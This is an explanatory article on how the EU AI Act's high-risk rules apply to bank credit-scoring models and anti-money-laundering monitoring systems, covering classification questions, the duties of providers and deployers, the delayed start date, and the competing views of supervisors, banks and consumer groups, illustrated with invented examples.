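# The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for credit scoring and anti-money-laundering systems

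## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the two kinds of bank system

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and its strictest duties apply to uses classed as high-risk. These include assessing whether an individual is likely to repay a loan but mostly exclude screening payments for signs of money laundering, even though a bank may run both kinds of system on the same customers' data. The high-risk duties for credit systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than legislators first planned.

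### How a credit score becomes a decision

A creditworthiness assessment evaluates a person's ability and willingness to repay, and a credit score is the number, rank or label that represents the result. Most scores are based on an estimated probability of default. Lenders commonly count a borrower as in default if they fall 90 days behind on payments within the next twelve months. To estimate this probability, a lender uses past loans with known outcomes to fit a formula that relates the facts available at application to those outcomes.

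Marta, an invented applicant, wants to borrow €12,000 for a car. The bank uses data from her application form, her current account and a credit bureau, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders. In this example, the bank uses logistic regression, the traditional method, which adds up weighted facts into a total z and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sum starts at −4.5. Loan repayments would take 30% of Marta's income, which adds 0.75. One missed payment in the past two years adds 0.60, a half-used overdraft adds 0.55, and four years in the same job subtract 0.40. The total is −3.0, so her estimated probability of default is 4.7%. Lenders often convert this probability into points. On a scale where 600 points stand for odds of 20 to 1 in favour of repayment, and every further 20 points double the odds, Marta scores 600.

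The bank still needs a cut-off. In a simplified case, a repaid loan earns it €400 and a defaulted one costs it €7,600. Lending then breaks even at a default probability of 5%, because 95% of €400 and 5% of €7,600 are both €380. Marta's probability is just under 5%, so she gets her loan. A second missed payment would have raised it to 8.3%, and the bank would have refused her. Retraining the model on newer data could also lead to a refusal, even if her finances stayed the same. If her total moved from −3.0 to −2.9, her probability would rise to 5.2%. The Act does not define how much movement of this kind is acceptable.

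In practice, fixed rules exclude some applicants before any model runs, an employee may review cases near the cut-off, and the score may determine the interest rate as well as whether the loan is approved. Many lenders have also moved from the weighted sum to machine-learning methods such as gradient-boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision rules. Such a model can pick up combinations that a simple sum misses (a high overdraft might matter more for someone in a new job), but nobody can then explain Marta's result as four additions and subtractions. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, lists accuracy and predictive power as the benefits of AI in credit scoring, but its short factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) does not quantify the improvement.

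### How transaction monitoring works

Banks must also watch for customers who use their accounts to launder money. Suppose a café owner makes €9,000 cash deposits on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, then sends €25,000 to a newly founded company abroad on Saturday. An older monitoring system applies rules written by compliance staff. One rule might flag any account that takes in more than €20,000 in cash within a week and sends most of it on within two days. A machine-learning system compares the payments with the customer's history, or with those of similar businesses, and computes how unusual they are. A case that either system flags is called an alert.

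An analyst then checks the bank's records for the café's declared turnover, any earlier alerts and who owns the company abroad. An invoice might show, for example, that the money paid for a coffee machine. Most alerts end at this stage as false alarms. If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, the case goes to the bank's compliance officer, who decides whether there are grounds for suspicion. If there are, the officer files a suspicious-activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that analyses such reports and passes them on to the police or prosecutors. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

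Anti-money-laundering monitoring differs from credit scoring in two important ways. Marta knows that the bank has judged her and can ask why, whereas the café owner may never find out. The lender also eventually sees whether borrowers like Marta repaid, so it can check predicted defaults against actual ones. A bank seldom hears whether its report led to a conviction and hardly ever learns of the laundering it missed, so the accuracy of a monitoring system is much harder to quantify.

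### How many banks use AI

In September 2025 the EBA put the share of EU banks that deploy AI at 92%, with the other 8% running pilots or discussing possible uses. It also found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, a category that included notifying customers of suspicious activity. A bank whose only AI is a chatbot counts towards the 92% the same as one that scores every borrower by machine learning. The EBA's factsheet lists credit scoring and anti-money-laundering work among the uses but gives no percentage for either.

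The EBA's later survey questions come closer to the facts that determine how the Act applies. In its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered in the spring, the EBA asked, for each AI use, which technique the bank employs, whether it comes from a large technology company, whether the bank bought it ready-made or developed it in-house, and where it runs. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), published in June, says banks are adopting AI faster. It reminds them to include AI tools in their compliance with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on IT risk in finance, and to consider what the AI Act may mean for them.

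### The high-risk class and the bank's two roles

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, and the third covers limited-risk systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds few or no duties for the many remaining systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. The Commission gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a listed use. Annex III does not list a bank's own anti-money-laundering monitoring.

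A system's legal class depends on its intended purpose. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider intends, as it appears in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor's brochure can therefore affect how its software is classified.

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that buys a score from a software company is normally only a deployer. A bank that builds its own model is a provider even if it never supplies the model to anyone else, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply "for own use". It is also a deployer once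 its loan officers start to use the model. A bank can also become the provider of a system it bought if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially, or gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The table gives the main duties. Articles 9 to 15 describe properties the system must have, and the provider answers for them.

| Article | Who | Duty in plain words |
|---|---|---|
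| 9 | Provider | Find, test for and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Provider | Use relevant and representative data, and check them for bias |
| 11 | Provider | Write the technical documentation before release and keep it current |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output |
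| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17 | Provider | Run a quality management system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep logs, and tell applicants about its use |
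| 27 | Deployer | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision |

A bank that builds its own scoring model must meet every high-risk requirement. The Act makes some allowance for banks' existing obligations. To meet most of Article 17, for example, a bank can rely on the internal governance that financial services law already requires.

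### Who will enforce the rules, and from when

For most products, EU countries appoint a market surveillance authority to enforce the rules. For high-risk systems that banks use in direct connection with financial services, Article 74 gives that job to the national authority that already supervises the bank. A country may choose another authority if it ensures coordination between the two. The supervisor will be able to demand the documentation, order corrections and, as a last resort, take a system out of use. National authorities must give the European Central Bank any findings that are of prudential interest to it.

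The 2026 reform left this arrangement in place. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Commission's AI Office gained exclusive power over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but national authorities kept primary competence for financial institutions.

The maximum fine for breaching the provider's duties, or the deployer's duties in Article 26, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €20 billion, this is €600 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts. The higher ceiling often quoted in guides to the Act, €35 million or 7%, is for banned practices. As adopted in 2024, the list of breaches subject to the 3% ceiling does not include breaches of Articles 27 and 86, so penalties for a missing impact assessment or a refused explanation depend more on each country's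 rules.

None of this applies to credit scoring yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, with separate treatment for some models already in use. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

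The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that should supervise and assess compliance. Cooley treats the late standards as the main reason for the postponement of the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, points out that the postponement did not change the requirements for risk management, documentation and conformity assessment, and that meeting them takes considerable time. Some rules outside the high-risk class already apply to banks. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. Since 2 August 2026, banks have also had to make sure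 customers know when they are talking to a chatbot.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

The missing technical standard holds up the law because of how the high-risk requirements are worded. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. No outside body has to approve a credit-scoring system before release. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration and takes responsibility for it. A bank therefore has to decide on its own what "appropriate" means, and learns only later whether its supervisor agrees.

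A harmonised standard is meant to narrow that gap. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one and, if it accepts the result, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Article 40 gives a provider that follows a cited standard a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. A draft, or an international standard that the Commission has not cited, may be useful guidance but creates no presumption.

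Following the standard is voluntary, but a bank that meets Article 15 in another way must prove its compliance without the presumption. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. If a standard told lenders how to measure accuracy but set no minimum, a bank that followed it could rely on the presumption for its method of measurement but would still have to justify the level of accuracy it reached. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can, under certain conditions, write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. Neither standards nor common specifications give a lender a presumption for its duties as a deployer under Articles 26, 27 and 86.

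## Three views of what the Act requires of banks

Articles 9 to 15 cover many subjects on which banks already follow rules, such as data quality, model testing and record-keeping. Banks, with some support from supervisors, conclude that financial law already covers most of what the Act requires. Consumer groups and some lawyers answer that much of that law protects the lender and the financial system, so complying with it shows little about how a bank treats applicants. A third view, common among banks and AI companies, is that nobody can test compliance with words like "appropriate" until someone sets measurable limits. The views overlap, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has made arguments for the first two in a single document.

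### Financial law already does most of the work

The main text for this view is a letter from the EBA to the Commission's financial-services and digital departments. The letter is dated 21 November 2025 and was published on 17 December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA began the work behind the letter in January 2025, when it set up a team to compare the Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking and payments law. The team concentrated on creditworthiness and credit scoring.

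The comparison separates the duties by how far the Act lets a bank rely on financial law. The table gives the main ones.

| What the Act allows | Main duties | Effect for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Financial law can satisfy the duty, wholly or partly | Quality management; keeping documentation and logs; monitoring by the deployer | Existing governance rules and records count towards compliance |
| The bank may combine the duty with an existing process | Risk management; monitoring by the provider after release | One process can serve both laws, if it contains everything the Act requires |
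| No relief | Data governance; transparency to deployers; human oversight; accuracy and cybersecurity | Existing controls may help as evidence, but the bank must show compliance with the Act itself |

Even the relief in the top row is only partial, because the quality-management shortcut in Article 17 does not cover risk management, monitoring after release or the reporting of serious incidents.

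Banks are most frustrated by the requirements in the bottom row, because financial law often covers the same subjects. The law firm Hogan Lovells' overview, *AI regulation in financial services*, notes that the Act offers no relief on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where banks already face extensive requirements. It also reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions between the Act and financial law. A bank can therefore comply with both, but may have to show separately under each that it meets similar requirements.

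The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on the European Commission's proposal from 19 November 2025* (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same letter. The committee, which represents the country's main banking associations, argues that capital rules, IT-risk rules and consumer credit law already cover the Act's key requirements. It wants legislators to extend the quality-management shortcut to other overlapping duties. It expects this to lower costs without reducing protection, because banks would use controls that supervisors have already tested.

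The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks in wholesale markets, makes a similar case in its reply to a Commission consultation, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). AFME says credit-scoring models are already subject to validation, audit and monitoring by supervisors. It asks the Commission to confirm "full substituted compliance" for quality management and for monitoring by both providers and deployers, so that following financial law would be enough to meet those requirements.

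Bank associations disagree about whether credit scoring should be left to financial law. The Association of German Public Banks (VÖB, 2025), a member of the German committee, wanted legislators to remove overlaps and give financial supervisors the main responsibility. But it also wanted creditworthiness decisions "derived from real AI-Models" to stay in the high-risk class.

The weak point of this view is its assumption that banks subject to a rule have working controls. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that when the ECB looked at banks' use of AI, it found only a few examples of firms that effectively applied data-management standards and adapted them to AI models. Those banks were already subject to financial law, so the finding counts against treating existing rules as proof of adequate data governance, though it doesn't show that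 the AI Act would have done better.

### What protects the bank may not protect the applicant

Banking supervision aims mainly to keep banks solvent and the financial system stable. The AI Act is also meant to protect the fundamental rights of the people an AI system affects. Hogan Lovells infers from this difference that complying with banking rules does not automatically mean complying with the Act. Banks can reuse their model controls, but the firm expects them to need separate evidence, particularly on bias testing and data governance.

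An invented example shows how the two aims can diverge. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and 1,000 of them are newcomers to the country with short credit histories. A model predicts that 4% of the long-term residents and 6% of the newcomers would default, 420 people in all. In fact 4.2% of each group would default, which is also 420 people, so the model predicts the total correctly. But Marta's bank uses a 5% cut-off, so it would refuse a typical newcomer, even though newcomers are as likely to repay as long-term residents.

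The bank has a reason to correct this error, since it is turning away profitable customers, and a careful validator would check the groups separately. However, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the error can persist for years without appearing in its losses.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a bank supervisor. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB welcomes the rule that banks can meet some of the Act's duties through financial law, because it spares them double reporting and conflicting instructions. But it says bank supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review the Act's requirements or pursue breaches of them. Their mandate and priorities are different. In an annex, the ECB warns that the rule might mislead banks into thinking that the ECB applies the AI Act when it supervises them. A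 clean report from the ECB would therefore be weak evidence that a scoring system treats applicants as the Act requires.

Consumer organisations focus on the people these systems affect. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) represents more than 40 national groups. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), BEUC opposed extending the lighter duties for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees. Such companies can run creditworthiness systems that affect very large numbers of people, and BEUC argues that the duties should depend on that risk rather than on company size.

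Finance Watch, an NGO that campaigns on financial regulation, considers the AI Act too narrow. MLex's *Don't delay EU AI rules, address risks unique to retail finance* (2025) lists the NGO's demands: high-risk status for AI in all retail financial services, additional rules for risks specific to finance, and EU-wide rules on liability for AI. In a presentation for Finance Watch, Norwood (2026) also called for limits on the data that financial AI systems may use and a right to human review of the systems' decisions.

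That last demand also shows that the second view is too broad in claiming that financial law protects only the lender. Norwood wants the right to human review to follow the model of the EU's new consumer credit rules, which are themselves financial law. The claim fits capital rules well but consumer credit law badly, and the German committee cites both as evidence that banks are already covered. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) calls sector-specific laws "ill-equipped to address AI-related risks", but its examples are medical devices and toys, so the same claim about consumer credit law would need separate support.

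### Nobody can test the duties without measurable limits

To test a scoring system, an auditor needs a quantity to measure, a way to measure it and a limit that separates a pass from a failure. Article 15 names accuracy but sets no limit. Two honest auditors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different quantities. In the example above, the model passes if the auditor compares total predicted defaults with total actual defaults, but does badly if the auditor makes the same comparison for newcomers alone.

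In its consultation reply, AFME raises practical questions for banks' compliance departments. It asks what percentage of influence on a decision counts as "material" when software screens loan applications before an employee decides, and what a bank should do if different thresholds in its fundamental rights assessment conflict. It also asks which events a deployer should log, how a bank can show that its human overseers are competent, and how it can prove that its data are "relevant and sufficiently representative".

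The German Banking Industry Committee is more concerned with planning. Banks have to schedule IT changes, new controls and several rounds of internal approval, and the committee says they cannot reserve staff for requirements that nobody has defined. It asks for guidelines with worked examples from financial practice. AI companies face the same difficulty as suppliers. EAIF (2025), a position paper on behalf of European AI start-ups, said harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements were unlikely to be ready in time.

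The Commission's case for postponing the rules supports part of this argument. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (AFME, 2026) quotes the Commission, which cites the missing standards as one of the causes. Euronews (2025) reported a broader explanation, that member states had not done enough to implement the Act and companies needed time to adapt to complex rules. These reasons show that banks lacked practical guidance, but not that every duty is impossible to test without it.

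Some duties need no numerical limit. A supervisor can check whether a bank told applicants about the system, kept its logs and assessed the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 9 requires providers to test performance against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance, so a supervisor can at least hold a bank to its own figures. But the supervisor has no common standard for judging whether those figures are good enough. The third view is strongest when limited to accuracy, robustness and the quality of human oversight, where a bank could choose an easy target and then meet it.

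BEUC also objected to vague wording, saying that the proposal to let companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias did not define "effectiveness" or provide a clear way to verify compliance independently. But it wanted legislators to reject or tightly restrict that permission, whereas the banks responded to vague duties by asking for more guidance and more time.

### How banks and consumer groups received the delay

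EFR (2025), a paper from a financial-industry group, records the sector's request for one more year, made before the Commission proposed a postponement. The sector eventually got 16 months.

Banks nevertheless disliked the Commission's proposed timetable. The high-risk duties for credit scoring would have started six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards and guidance were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The German committee called six months practically impossible for banks, which could not predict when that period would begin. AFME asked for a fixed start on 2 December 2027, and for a further extension if the final standards and guidelines were not complete by the end of 2026. Legislators chose the fixed date, which made planning easier but means that the duties can begin before the standards are finished.

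Consumer groups opposed the delay from the start. vzbv (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations, rejected any "stop-the-clock" and any narrowing of the high-risk list because it said both would prevent consumers from exercising their rights. When the Commission published its proposal, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch told Euronews that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person's knowledge. He did not estimate how often this happens. Data protection and consumer credit law continue to apply during the delay, so applicants still have some protection.

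After the Council's final vote, BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the survival of the stricter rules for credit scoring, whose high-risk classification consumer advocates had defended. Its main objection was to the sixteen-month delay, which meant lenders would not have to prove that their systems were safe until December 2027.

### Where the views part

Marta's score comes from logistic regression, and the ECB wants legislators to exclude such models from the high-risk class when banks use them on their own. It argues that people can fully explain these models through a small, stable set of weights, and that the Act's stricter duties are meant for systems whose workings are hard to see. But a transparent formula could make the same unfair predictions about the newcomers in the example. The chapter *Artificial intelligence and financial services* discusses biased models and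 the use of personal data, as well as opacity, as concerns in finance. The ECB's exclusion makes sense if opacity is the reason for regulating credit scores, but the choice of technique matters much less if the aim is to prevent unfair refusals.

**Duplication.** Banks must also use the models behind their capital calculations when they approve credit, so those models are closely tied to their credit scores. The ECB expects bank supervisors and AI Act authorities to examine these linked models at different times and possibly give conflicting instructions. It wants a clear legal basis for sharing its findings with those authorities, but concedes that better communication would not remove the underlying conflict. AFME wants existing financial authorities to oversee all AI at banks. A single authority could save a bank from answering the same question twice, but that authority would still have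 to apply two laws with different aims.

Data protection law imposes further requirements on banks. In *Unfit for purpose?*, Arnal (2025) points to the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment, which brought widely used scoring practices under closer scrutiny as automated decisions. Arnal argues that the resulting requirements overlap and sometimes conflict with the AI Act's. Consumer advocates may consider some of this duplication worthwhile, because an authority looking for unfair refusals could find problems that a solvency check misses.

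**Human review.** The European Parliament has stressed that fully autonomous AI systems in finance should be subject to human oversight, and Finance Watch wants customers to have a right to it. The German committee lists human oversight among the duties for which banks already have comparable structures. None of these positions settles whether a reviewer improves the decision. An employee who sees only Marta's 5.2% and the 5% cut-off has little reason to overrule the model, but may have good reason if they can check whether her missed payment was a bank error. Under the third view, banks would also have to measure how well review works, for example by the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch.

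The German committee looks to Commission guidelines to set the limits, while the start-ups are waiting for harmonised standards. The ECB asked legislators to state that such standards are voluntary and do not restrict its supervision of banks. The limits could differ depending on who writes them. When retraining raises Marta's estimated probability of default from 4.7% to 5.2%, the bank's expected result on her loan changes from a gain of €24 to a loss of €16. A supervisor concerned with solvency could reasonably ignore a €40 difference on one loan, but it decides whether Marta can buy the car.

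## Which credit and anti-money-laundering systems are high-risk

To find out whether a system is high-risk, a bank has to answer four questions in order:

1. Does the software count as an AI system under the Act?
2. Does Annex III list its intended purpose? For a lender, the entry that matters is point 5(b), on creditworthiness and credit scores.
3. Does the exception for detecting financial fraud apply?
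4. Does the system have such a minor role that Article 6(3) exempts it?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest answers so far. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the draft was due on 2 February, and the delay helped the Digital Omnibus pass quickly. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but by early December the Commission did not appear to have published one.

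Even the Commission's final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that classifies its system differently will need to document its reasons.

### Is a simple scorecard AI at all?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Such a system may adapt after release but does not have to. The European Commission stresses that some automated decision-making software falls outside this definition, so the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to it.

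Under Recital 12 of the Act, software that only applies rules set by people is not an AI system. An example is software that adds up a credit score from a points sheet written by a lender's credit staff, with 30 points for a permanent job and 40 off for a missed payment. Gradient-boosted trees clearly meet the definition of an AI system, because they derive their rules from past loans.

Marta's logistic regression lies in between. The bank's analysts chose which facts to include, but a computer estimated the weights from past loans. The argument for counting the model as an AI system is that this estimation is the inference the Act describes. The argument against relies on the Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, from February 2025, which exclude systems used to improve or speed up established optimisation methods and name linear and logistic regression among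 those methods. Read broadly, this exclusion covers every traditional scorecard. It can also be read as covering only software that speeds up a calculation, in which case it would not apply to a model that predicts whether a person will repay.

The narrow reading fits the Act better, because the definition contains no minimum level of complexity. But the question is open enough that the ECB asked legislators for an explicit exclusion, and a bank that relies on the broad reading risks the Court rejecting it. Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, a vendor's guide for lenders, states that there is no ambiguity and that the classification does not depend on the technology or the complexity of the model. That describes Annex III fairly, but it does not address whether the model is an AI system in the first place.

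### Whose credit, and for what?

Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score (Springlex, 2024). Legislators listed these systems because the scores determine people's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may continue old patterns of discrimination or create new ones (Recital 58, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu).

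The Act defines neither creditworthiness nor a credit score. In its draft, the European Commission extends creditworthiness beyond repaying credit to paying for services. The data used may be financial, such as income and payment history, or demographic, such as age, education and place of residence. A system that evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score is on the Act's high-risk list. This applies no matter who makes the final decision, so a credit bureau's scoring system is high-risk if the bureau passes its scores to a bank, landlord or phone company that uses them to accept or refuse people.

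**Businesses and their owners.** "Natural persons" include sole traders, but the Commission also considers which data a system uses. If a café owner runs the café in their own name and asks for a loan, a system that looks only at the café's figures does not evaluate a natural person. If it also looks at the owner's private finances, it presumably does. Scoring a company is also outside point 5(b). The Commission applies the same exclusion when an owner's own creditworthiness backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. This is hard to reconcile with the preceding sentence in the draft, which excludes a system only if it is not meant to evaluate anyone's personal finances. An owner who guarantees the loan can lose their savings if the company fails, and may reasonably feel that the bank has evaluated them.

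**Essential services.** The Commission also limits point 5(b) to credit assessments for services that people need in order to take a full part in society or improve their standard of living. Its list of essential financial services includes:

- a bank account
- payment services, including a temporary overdraft that supports a payment
- loans and credit in general, and mortgages
- a higher credit line or credit-card limit
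- public schemes with a credit element, such as student support or subsidised loans for first-time buyers.

Buying securities, margin trading (borrowing against securities to invest), complex financial instruments, premium credit cards and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans" are not essential. Neither list names Marta's car loan, but it looks much more like ordinary consumer credit than a holiday loan.

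This line probably has little practical effect. A system used for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk, so a lender that scores car loans and holiday loans with the same model does not benefit. A provider that wants the exclusion has to show the authority that its system is meant solely for non-essential services. The legal basis is also weaker than for the rest of the draft, because the phrase "essential services" comes from the heading of point 5 and Recital 58, not from point 5(b) itself. Someone refused a holiday loan could argue in court that point 5(b) covers every assessment of a person's creditworthiness.

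### Systems around the credit decision

The European Commission leaves most other models that banks run on borrowers' data off the high-risk list. A system intended only for pricing is outside point 5(b), even if it uses the result of a credit assessment. For example, if one model estimates a borrower's probability of default at 4.7% and a separate model uses that estimate to set an interest rate of 7.9%, only the first model is high-risk. If a single system does both in one integrated process, the whole system is high-risk.

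This gives lenders a reason to split their software, which the Commission has tried to prevent. Under its draft, authorities are to treat several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft does not explain how this general rule fits with the exclusion for pricing. Whether pricing is excluded matters most for expensive loans, because a 30% rate may keep Marta from borrowing just as a refusal would.

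A tool that values collateral is outside point 5(b) as long as it assesses only the asset, for example how easily the bank could sell Marta's car. A tool that monitors existing loans for early signs of distress is also outside it if the tool serves solely internal prudential purposes. If the bank also used those warnings to decide whether Marta could have a higher overdraft, this exclusion would no longer apply, because the tool would be assessing her creditworthiness for one of the services on the Commission's list.

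Marketing models and complaint-handling systems are also not high-risk, unless they take part in the credit assessment. Customer-support tools that tell applicants, while they fill in the form, how particular answers may affect their chance of approval are excluded too. The Commission reasons that such a tool only helps people prepare an application. But it could also discourage someone from applying, in which case no high-risk system would score them.

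Recital 58 states that models for calculating a bank's capital requirements should not be high-risk, but banking law obliges banks to use these models in credit decisions too. The Commission's answer depends on whether one system does both jobs or two separate systems do. A model that only calculates capital requirements is not high-risk, but one that also scores applicants is, whichever purpose is the main one. If a separate credit-scoring system uses the capital model's output, only the scoring system is high-risk. Whether a bank has one system or two depends, case by case, on software components, objectives and interfaces, so two banks with nearly the same models may get different answers.

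### The fraud exception

Point 5(b) excludes AI systems used to detect financial fraud. The typical case in the draft is a tool that spots forged or altered documents, such as identity cards, income statements and bank statements. If someone inflates the salary on a payslip, the tool might detect a change of typeface in the middle of the number.

The European Commission says the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. The system should mainly look for patterns and anomalies, and not assess whether the person is able or willing to repay. Such a system stays outside point 5(b) even when its output is used in the credit assessment. For example, a warning about a forged payslip can lead to a loan refusal without making the detector high-risk.

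Two passages of the draft are hard to reconcile on systems with mixed purposes. In the passage on fraud, a system's main purpose determines whether it is high-risk. In the passage on capital models, the Commission writes that the main purpose is irrelevant and that a system is high-risk if any of its purposes is in point 5(b). A vendor whose software is 80% fraud detector and 20% credit scorer could quote either passage. One way to reconcile them is to read the fraud exception as covering a fraud detector whose warnings someone else uses in a credit decision, but not a detector that also produces the credit score. This reading prevents a provider from removing a credit score from the high-risk list by adding a large fraud module.

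Insurers have no such exception. The law firm William Fry points out that a system for assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud function is really a separate system.

### The filter for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment.

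A system that profiles people can never use this filter. Profiling, as defined in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Scoring an individual's credit is profiling, so a system that does this cannot use the filter even if the bank calls the score preparatory or a loan officer makes the final decision.

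The filter is therefore useful only for tools that handle a loan file without judging the applicant, such as software that sorts Marta's scanned documents into fixed folders for payslips, bank statements and identity papers. The European Commission would withdraw the exemption if the software also marked documents as more or less useful, since that is a judgement about the case. A tool also doesn't qualify if its output structures or feeds something that materially influences an individual decision. This could exclude a payslip reader that passes Marta's income straight to the scoring model. If the tool misread €2,800 as €2,300, her repayments would appear to take up a larger share of her income, and she might be refused the loan because of a procedural error.

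Tools that check the lender's own staff can be either high-risk or exempt. A bank might compare completed loan decisions to find branches that depart from its usual practice, which is the kind of quality control the exemption covers. But if the tool evaluates individual loan officers, it profiles them and loses the exemption. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a similar tool that checks recruiters.

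Providers apply the filter themselves and must document their reasoning before release. According to the draft, which predates the July amendments, they must also register exempted systems in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can review the classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### Why most anti-money-laundering tools are not on the list

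Annex III is an exhaustive list, and none of its entries mentions anti-money-laundering (AML) tools. Two entries, point 5(b) on credit and point 6 on law enforcement, are close enough to cause confusion.

According to the European Commission, AML systems fall outside point 5(b) as long as their intended use does not include assessing creditworthiness. An AML system may be high-risk if it is "functionally linked" to a credit assessment and also intended for one. The Commission also says that AML systems do not benefit from the fraud exception, because other EU legislation regulates them and they are "not related to financial fraud". This does not by itself make them high-risk, since the exception matters only for systems that point 5(b) would otherwise cover.

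The reason given for denying AML tools the fraud-detection exception is factually weak, since much laundered money comes from fraud. Even so, the exception lets a fraud detector feed its warnings into a credit decision without becoming high-risk, but does not cover an AML tool used the same way.

It is less clear how closely an AML system must be linked to credit scoring to be high-risk. Suppose the café owner applies for a personal loan, and the bank's credit model uses the AML system's risk rating as an input. The credit model is high-risk in any case. Although the two systems are functionally linked, the AML tool is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes assessing credit. If the provider designed or advertised the rating for that use, the tool is very likely high-risk. If the provider built the rating only for monitoring, the tool is better compared to the capital models, which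 do not become high-risk by supplying an input to a credit-scoring system. However, an authority could cite the general rule on combined systems and treat the two as one system.

Point 6 covers several uses of AI in criminal matters, including profiling people while detecting or investigating offences. It applies only to systems for use by law enforcement authorities, by others on their behalf, or by EU bodies that support them. A bank monitors payments because AML law requires it to, and the Commission does not regard this as acting for the police. The Commission's example is an accounting firm that uses AI to detect laundering, and the same reasoning applies to a bank. This could change if the police delegated part of an investigation to a bank or asked it to help in a specific case.

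Financial intelligence units are public bodies, so point 6, on law enforcement, is more likely to cover them. Recital 59 excludes them from the law enforcement category when they carry out administrative tasks analysing information under EU AML law. The Commission looks at the task rather than the authority's name. A unit within a police force could therefore use one system for administrative analysis, which point 6 would not cover, and another to profile suspects, which it would.

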